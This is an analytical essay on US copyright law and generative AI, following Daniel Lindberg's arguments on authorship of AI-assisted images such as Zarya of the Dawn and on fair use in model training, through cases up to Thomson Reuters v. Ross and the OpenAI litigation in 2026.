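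In *Feist* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court required a work to be at least slightly creative and to originate with the person who claims it. Lindberg concentrated on the first requirement. Authors Alliance's *Copyright Office Issues Opinion Letter on Copyright in AI-Generated Images* (2023) read the Zarya decision as resting partly on a lack of creativity, but in the Allen case the Office says it never found the picture insufficiently creative. It objects that the creativity was not Allen's. To answer that objection, Lindberg has to show that Kashtanova's choices contributed expression, and not just ideas, to the finished image.

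The repeated prompting is his best evidence for this, but the Office uses it against him. Someone who tries 600 prompts may be steering towards a picture already in mind, or may be waiting for a lucky result. The Office points out that there is no evidence Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th. But they presumably affected Allen, who learned from each failure what to write next, much as a painter learns from sketches. A record of the prompts and results would show which description fits better, but Allen refused to give the Office his prompts, comparing this to explaining a magic trick.

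### The comparison with photography

Lindberg called photography the closest comparison, and three old cases support him. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), a company that had copied a portrait of Oscar Wilde argued that photographs had no human author because a machine made them. The Supreme Court disagreed, finding that the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. In *Bleistein* (1903), a case about circus posters, the same court told judges not to demand artistic merit. In *Jewelers' Circular* (1921), a dispute over a trade directory, Judge Learned Hand wrote that even the simplest photograph shows the photographer's personal influence. The Supreme Court has since rejected the main holding of *Jewelers' Circular*, that labour alone can earn copyright, but not Hand's remark about photographs.

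As a result, nearly every photograph has copyright. A tourist who takes a phone photo of the Eiffel Tower owns the copyright in it, even though the phone sets the focus, exposure and colour. Kashtanova made many more decisions about each panel of the comic, and Lindberg argues that if the tourist's few choices are enough for copyright, Kashtanova's should be too.

The Office answers that the Supreme Court protected Sarony's portrait because his choices were visible in it. It also points out that photographers do not own everything in their pictures. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013), an appeals court considered a photograph of a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders outside a church. The court held that the photographer had no copyright in the pose, the clothes or the church, because he had only recorded them.

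If a court treated Kashtanova exactly like a photographer, Kashtanova would own only the expression they had contributed. Much of what a prompt specifies, such as soft lighting or a woman with curly hair, is an idea that anyone may use. A tourist who takes a photograph owns the exact framing and the moment, but in a Midjourney picture the model and the noise largely determine the framing. Lindberg's comparison with photography shows that using a machine does not rule out authorship, which the Office accepts, but it does not show that writing a typical prompt is equivalent to pointing a camera.

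Readers of Lindberg's article were divided. One who had made AI art said it felt more like searching Google Images, because "you just settle with the option" nearest to what you wanted. Another said the comparisons with photography and Pollock had changed his mind, at least enough to think the artist should own the prompt. A third thought *Sarony* settled the matter.

The Office's comparison with a painter is also imperfect, because when a court refuses copyright to someone who commissioned a picture, another person usually has a better claim. Midjourney cannot be an author, so if Kashtanova is not the author either, nobody is. The Office accepts this result. An appeals court had already reached it when it refused copyright in a wildflower garden because the garden's form came from nature. The Office also cites a suit in the name of a monkey that had photographed itself, but that court ruled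 on whether the monkey could sue, not on whether a person was the author. Without a rival author, recognising Kashtanova's claim would take nothing from anyone else who helped make the picture, but that does not prove that Kashtanova was the author.

### How far should copyright in AI output reach?

In 2023 Lindberg went well beyond Kashtanova's case, concluding that almost every work made with AI should have copyright. He predicted that the Copyright Office would repeat the history of photography.

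Creative Commons' *Zarya of the Dawn* (2023) takes the opposite view, that a simple text prompt should not be enough. The non-profit, which publishes licences for sharing creative work, would require significant and direct human input. Lindberg's own 2008 book provides grounds for another objection. He justified copyright there by arguing that new work is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. A picture generated in a minute is also cheap to produce, so its maker hardly needs copyright to recover the cost. This objection is much weaker against someone like Kashtanova, who spent far longer on each picture.

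A broad rule would also let one person claim copyright in thousands of pictures in an afternoon. That would do less harm than it might seem, because copyright forbids only copying, so someone who independently makes a similar picture does not infringe. But a small publisher would still find it hard to know which pictures were safe to reuse.

### What has happened to the prediction

The U.S. Copyright Office (2023) soon turned the Zarya decision into general policy. Its guidance, published on 16 March 2023, gives the comic as an example of a copyrighted work whose individual images are not copyrighted. Applicants now have to disclose AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim unless the amount is trivial.

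Kashtanova tried again with a picture called *Rose Enigma*, this time with lawyers from Morrison Foerster. Kashtanova had drawn it by hand and then used an image generator to turn the drawing into a more realistic picture that followed its lines. The Office registered it, but only for the parts of the drawing that remained visible in the result, not for what the software added. This was still a better outcome than for the pictures in *Zarya*.

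In January 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments, the Office published a report on copyright in AI output. It concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control to count as authors. People can, however, have copyright in their own material where it remains visible in the output, and in their creative changes to the output or arrangement of it. Soon afterwards the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture by Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI image company Invoke. Keirsey had generated an initial version, then repeatedly marked small areas for the software to fill again and chosen the results he wanted. The Office accepted his selection and arrangement of AI-generated parts within a single image as authorship, using the same reasoning it had applied to the pages of Kashtanova's comic.

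Such registrations are becoming common. The Office counted hundreds of registered works containing AI-generated material in January 2025, and a year later it told the court in the Allen case that it had registered thousands. Lindberg's prediction has therefore come partly true for people who edit and combine the software's output, but the Office has not changed its position on those who only write prompts. It still could, since 37 years passed between *Sarony* and Hand's remark that even the simplest photograph shows personal influence.

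The courts have so far settled an easier case, in which the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, for example, which makes no sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. Thaler had claimed no creative part in the picture, so the court did not have to decide how much a human must do, as IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) explains. The ruling is compatible with Lindberg's position, because he has always argued that Kashtanova, not Midjourney, was the author.

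Allen's suit raises the question that *Thaler* left open. He sued in Colorado in September 2024 and has since argued in court, as Lindberg did, that using AI is like using a camera, according to Weld's *Artist Seeking Copyright Of AI Image Equates Use To Cameras* (2025). Allen also says that the Office invented its test, which asks whether a person or a machine produced the "traditional elements of authorship". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Jason Allen v. Shira Perlmutter complaint* (2024) makes the same criticism and says that no federal court had ever used the phrase in a copyright decision. The Office traces the phrase to its 1965 annual report and says that it only restates what *Sarony* and later cases require. The case was still undecided on 7 July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and there is no sign of a ruling since.

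Ankit Sahni may have a better case. He photographed a sunset and used an app called RAGHAV to redraw it in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. After the Office refused to register the result, *Suryast*, his company sued in California on 8 May 2026. The photograph was plainly his own, and its composition is still visible in the finished picture. *Rose Enigma* suggests that the Office's rules could give him at least a narrow registration covering what survives of the photograph.

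Either plaintiff could win without settling who is the author of an AI-generated image. Both are asking a judge to find that the Office acted unreasonably, and the remedy might be only an order to re-examine the application with more attention to its facts. Allen could also lose on a side issue, because he refused the Office's offer to consider registering his own Photoshop changes if he gave up his claim to the rest. The judge may therefore spend little time on who created the original image. The facts are also becoming outdated. The Office notes that the case does not concern the image generators released since early 2025, which let users correct a picture step by step in plain English.

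An appeals court could settle Lindberg's question by ruling in Allen's case on whether prompting and selection alone can make someone the author of a Midjourney image. A trial judge in Colorado could answer it first, but other courts would not have to follow that decision.

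## Whether training an AI model infringes copyright

Kashtanova's case concerned the output of an image generator, but Lindberg has written more about what goes into such models. By his own account he has worked on AI issues since 2008, and in 2023 he published an article in the Rutgers Business Law Review on how US copyright law applies to generative models. The article explains the technology to non-scientists and compares it with older technologies that courts had already ruled on. Lindberg concluded that building and using generative models is, in most cases, either outside copyright or fair use, according to his firm's summary, Taylor English's *Building and Using Generative Models Under US Copyright Law*. That September he gave a shortened version as a talk at Open Source Summit Europe in Bilbao. Edge (2023) reported on the talk for LWN in *AI from a legal perspective*.

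### The art inspector

Lindberg asked the Bilbao audience to imagine an inspector who has to examine all the art in the Louvre but knows nothing about art. The inspector measures everything he can think of, including each work's size, weight, materials and date, and the number of syllables in the artist's name. When he gets bored, he starts guessing each measurement before he takes it. He guesses badly at first, but after thousands or millions of paintings he can guess well from very little information, because he has picked up patterns that nobody taught him.

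Training a model repeats four steps billions of times: measure, predict, check and update. Given the words "it was a dark and stormy", a language model predicts the next word. The training program checks the prediction against the real text, then adjusts the model's weights slightly so that "night" becomes more likely and "elephant" less likely. The developer keeps the weights when training ends.

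Lindberg used this account to separate four legal questions that people tend to confuse, about the training, the finished model, the architecture and code (the model's design and the program that implements it), and the output. "The inputs are not the outputs," he said, "and neither one is actually that model in the middle." A company could therefore train a model legally and still be liable for a picture the model produced.

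### "Simply a pile of numbers"

Lindberg called a model's weights "simply a pile of numbers". In his view, a mechanical process produces them, so they lack the creative expression that copyright requires.

If he is right, many AI model licences are weaker than they look, although this is an inference from his claim and not part of it. Without copyright in the weights, a developer can enforce the licence conditions only as a contract, against people who agreed to them. Suppose a company releases a model under a copyleft licence, which requires improved versions to stay free, and one user breaches it by posting the weights elsewhere without conditions. The company can sue that user, but probably not a stranger who downloads the weights from the second site.

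The claim is slightly at odds with his argument for Kashtanova that a person's choices can earn copyright even when software makes the picture. Developers also make choices when they select the training data, adjust the process and discard unsatisfactory versions. Lindberg could answer that a picture expresses something to the people who look at it, whereas nobody reads weights. Nobody reads compiled software either, but it has copyright because a person wrote the code that the computer translated. No one wrote the weights in any form, so his view of them is probably right.

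Whether the weights infringe someone else's copyright is a separate question from whether anyone holds copyright in them. A zip file of a novel, like the weights, is a set of numbers produced by a mechanical process. The person who compressed the novel gains no copyright in the file, but sharing it still infringes the novelist's copyright.

Jacqueline Charlesworth (2025), a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, argues that models are more like the zip file than their makers admit. She writes that they "employ an algorithmic process to store the works they are fed" rather than learning as people do. This cannot be literally true of everything a large model trains on, because a model whose weights fill 16 gigabytes may have trained on tens of terabytes of text, thousands of times more than the weights could hold word for word. But a model can still store some of it, especially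 passages that recur often in the training data. Lindberg's inspector could likewise repaint a painting if he passed it ten thousand times and measured the colour of every square millimetre.

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) offer a more careful version of the argument in *The Files Are in the Computer*. They say a model has memorised a work when someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of the work from the model. Not all learning is memorisation, so most works may leave only statistical traces. But they argue that a model that has memorised a work is itself a copy of that work for the purposes of copyright law.

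Lindberg conceded part of this in Bilbao. Code allows fewer ways of expressing the same thing than English does, so a model will reproduce it more often. He said such a model has not memorised the code itself but has "memorized how to recreate it, which is a version of copying". That is hard to reconcile with the view that the weights are only statistics.

In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart, and reached opposite results, on whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. Neither ruling binds American courts. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store the training pictures. A Munich court then held, in a suit by the German music rights society GEMA, that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that they could reproduce. The difference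 is partly explained by the evidence in the Munich case, where simple prompts had led ChatGPT to produce recognisable lyrics.

### The Google Books argument

Lindberg began his legal argument by noting that copyright covers certain acts, such as copying, but not every use of a work. For example, anyone may count how often each character speaks in a novel and publish the results. Training involves that kind of analysis, but developers first make complete copies of the works and need fair use to excuse those copies.

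Courts decide fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the original's market or value. The first factor often depends on whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character instead of replacing the original.

Lindberg relied mainly on the Google Books case. Google scanned whole books without their authors' permission and let the public search them and read short snippets. A federal appeals court in New York held in 2015 that this was fair use, partly because a search index does not replace a book. Lindberg argued that training does effectively the same thing, because it takes measurements from a work and the result does not compete with that work.

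The comparison with Google Books works well for the copying but less well for what happens afterward. A student who searches Google Books for a Napoleonic general gets a list of books to read, while a chatbot may give her an account of his campaigns that leaves her with no reason to open any of them. Lindberg answered that copyright concerns "a very specific work that can be infringed" and does not protect an author's general ability to sell work. An account in new words uses the historians' facts, which anyone may do, but none of their expression. He expected courts to agree that models are fair use, but added that "nobody knows".

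He was less confident about the legality of what models produce. If a model produces text or an image exactly like one it trained on, in his words, "that's infringing". An inexact copy can also infringe, because US law protects a sufficiently detailed character as well as the particular pictures it appears in. A user who types "Iron Man" into an image generator therefore gets a completely new picture that infringes copyright.

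One reader of Edge's report asked who should pay in such cases. Few users can tell when an output copies a less famous work, and only the developer knows what went into the model. The reader thought a judge should hold developers responsible unless they give users enough information to stay within the law. Another replied that people who download files from the internet already have to judge for themselves. Users can do that when the output shows Iron Man, but not when it contains twenty lines of code from a project they have never heard of.

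### The first lawsuits

In Bilbao, Lindberg discussed five disputes. One law firm had filed four of them as class actions, and he said these were "not good lawyering". He thought anyone who wanted to protect artists should hope that judges would dismiss those four cases quickly.

In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers sued over Copilot, a tool that suggests code. Lindberg noticed that they never alleged ordinary copyright infringement, presumably because they could not find a copied passage. Instead, they claimed that GitHub had removed copyright notices and that everything Copilot produced was a derivative work of its training data. Lindberg replied that a derivative work must contain "specific expression from one work that has been copied into another". Without this requirement, a novelist would be liable to every author she had ever read. Bracha (2024) defends the requirement at length and argues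 that copyright owners invoke derivative works to win cases where they cannot show copying.

The artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI* called the image generator Stable Diffusion a "21st-century collage tool". Lindberg thought this was a bad analogy because a collage contains pieces of other pictures. He expected the judge to dismiss nearly all of the case, at least at first. The judge did so the following month but let the artists rewrite their complaint. In 2026, Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* listed the case among those still awaiting decisive motions.

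The comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors sued OpenAI and Meta. They showed that the companies' models could summarise Silverman's book and inferred that the models must contain it. Lindberg answered that summarising a book is fair use. He was right that a summary proves little, because a model could learn a plot from reviews. But some summaries are not fair use. In 1993 a New York appeals court ruled against the publisher of a guide to the television series *Twin Peaks* that retold its episodes in detail. Law360 reported that in October 2025 a Manhattan judge let authors pursue a claim over ChatGPT's output because they had alleged that some of it was substantially similar to their books.

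Lindberg thought Getty Images' claims against Stability AI were stronger because the agency could point to particular outputs: Stable Diffusion had produced pictures very like Getty's photographs, some with a mangled version of its watermark. He thought Getty's strongest argument was that the watermark infringed its trademark, which "is not a copyright argument". The outcome in London supported his view. Getty dropped its main copyright claims during the trial, lost the remaining one, and won only on trademarks, for some of the watermarked images.

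### Bartz and Kadrey

Two judges in the same California court issued the first American rulings on training generative models in June 2025, two days apart. Both found for the developer on training, as Lindberg had predicted. He does not seem to have commented publicly on the rulings.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company that makes Claude. Anthropic had bought and scanned some books and downloaded millions of others from pirate sites. Judge William Alsup considered each use separately, much as Lindberg had recommended, and called the training "transformative—spectacularly so". Hogan Lovells' *Rapid fire fair use decisions suggest AI training is permissible sometimes* reports that he reached this view largely because Claude produced new text that did not infringe. But White & Case's *Two California District Judges Rule That Using Books to Train AI is Fair Use* reports that he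 held that keeping the pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use, with "every factor" against it.

Lindberg's four questions leave out how the developer obtained the works. Anthropic settled a case over that issue for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Silverman's suit against the company, Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative and ruled for Meta, but warned that he had not declared the training lawful. He had found only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and that they had not gathered evidence for the right one, according to McDermott's *Anthropic and Meta fair use rulings on AI model training*. Lindberg had criticised the same lawyers' work two years earlier for a different reason, and he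 believed that copyright law does not allow the argument the judge thought they had missed.

### Market dilution

That argument is called market dilution. Suppose a developer trains a model on a hundred gardening guides, and its users then publish five thousand new ones. None of the new guides copies a sentence from the originals, but sales of the originals collapse. On Lindberg's view, the original authors have no copyright claim, because nobody has copied their expression into a competing book. Chhabria thought the loss could count under the fourth factor. The statute's wording gives him some support, because it tells courts to consider the effect of "the use" on the market for the original, and the use here is copying the guides to build the model.

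In a May 2025 report, the Copyright Office backed the theory and concluded that some AI training is fair use and some is not. The law professor Edward Lee, who argues against the theory in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, points out that the Office itself called it "uncharted territory". The report does not bind courts, and the government dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, days after the report's release (Center for Art Law, 2025).

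On 1 September 2026 the US Department of Justice took nearly the opposite position in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the combined New York litigation against OpenAI. The statement supports Lindberg on almost every point. The department treated collecting data, training and output as separate stages, relied on the Google Books ruling, and argued that training uses works to learn "statistical patterns", not to repeat what they express. It also called Chhabria's reasoning on market harm "deeply flawed", as IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) reported.

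The department gave the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. If dilution were a copyright harm, she would have owed him money whenever she published. This is a strong argument that competition alone does not infringe. It is less convincing on scale, since Didion wrote a few books over a lifetime and could not have flooded the market for Hemingway's. The filing, which the judge is free to ignore, is also partly a statement of industrial policy, and its arguments about national security and foreign competitors have little to do with the four fair use factors.

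Matthew Sag, a law professor who has long defended this kind of copying, agreed with most of the filing but thought it separated training from output too sharply. He imagined a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces new stories with J. K. Rowling's characters and plots. He wrote that it would be artificial to treat those stories as no evidence of why the developer copied the books. Sag would judge training and output separately but let a court consider how the developer handled output when it judges the training. The same correction applies to Lindberg's four questions, and *Bartz* is consistent with it, since Alsup relied on the absence of infringing output.

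### The Ross ruling and the OpenAI litigation

Four weeks after the government's filing, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* that Ross's AI training was not fair use. It was the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, and the most serious setback for Lindberg's position.

Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, which have no copyright. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos that paired legal questions with good and bad answers. The contractor took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters' database, Westlaw. The trial judge found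 that the contractor had copied 2,243 headnotes so closely that no reasonable jury could doubt it. Ross advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only for training and never republished them. The court regarded training as an intermediate step towards a rival product, and found the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial work ...* (2026). Ross therefore lost even though its output contained none of Thomson Reuters' expression. Lindberg's argument suggests that training is merely measurement and that only copied output can harm an owner. On that view, Ross should have had a good defence.

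The ruling may not apply widely, because Ross's system generated no new text and the court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI. Ross also competed directly with the product it had copied from, whereas a chatbot trained on millions of books does not substitute for any one of them in the same way. A newspaper whose readers get their news from a chatbot could more plausibly compare itself to Westlaw. Rights holders and their critics both treat the decision as important. Kevin Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, welcomed it for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called it a disservice to fair use.

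In the OpenAI litigation, the Copyright Alliance (2026) also argues that, because publishers now sell licences for AI training, a developer who trains on a book without paying deprives its owner of a fee for that specific work. Lindberg's reply to the dilution argument does not answer this. The argument is partly circular, because the owner is entitled to a fee only if training is not fair use. But the federal appeals court in New York accepted a similar argument in 1994, when it ruled against Texaco for photocopying journal articles that the company could have licensed. Sag doubts that licensing could ever cover the billions of works that large models need, which may be a reason to limit the argument to owners who sell such licences.

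According to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), US courts had not settled by 5 November 2026 whether training an AI model infringes copyright. Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the OpenAI cases, is bound by the New York appeals court's decisions in Google Books and Texaco, but not by the Philadelphia ruling against Ross.
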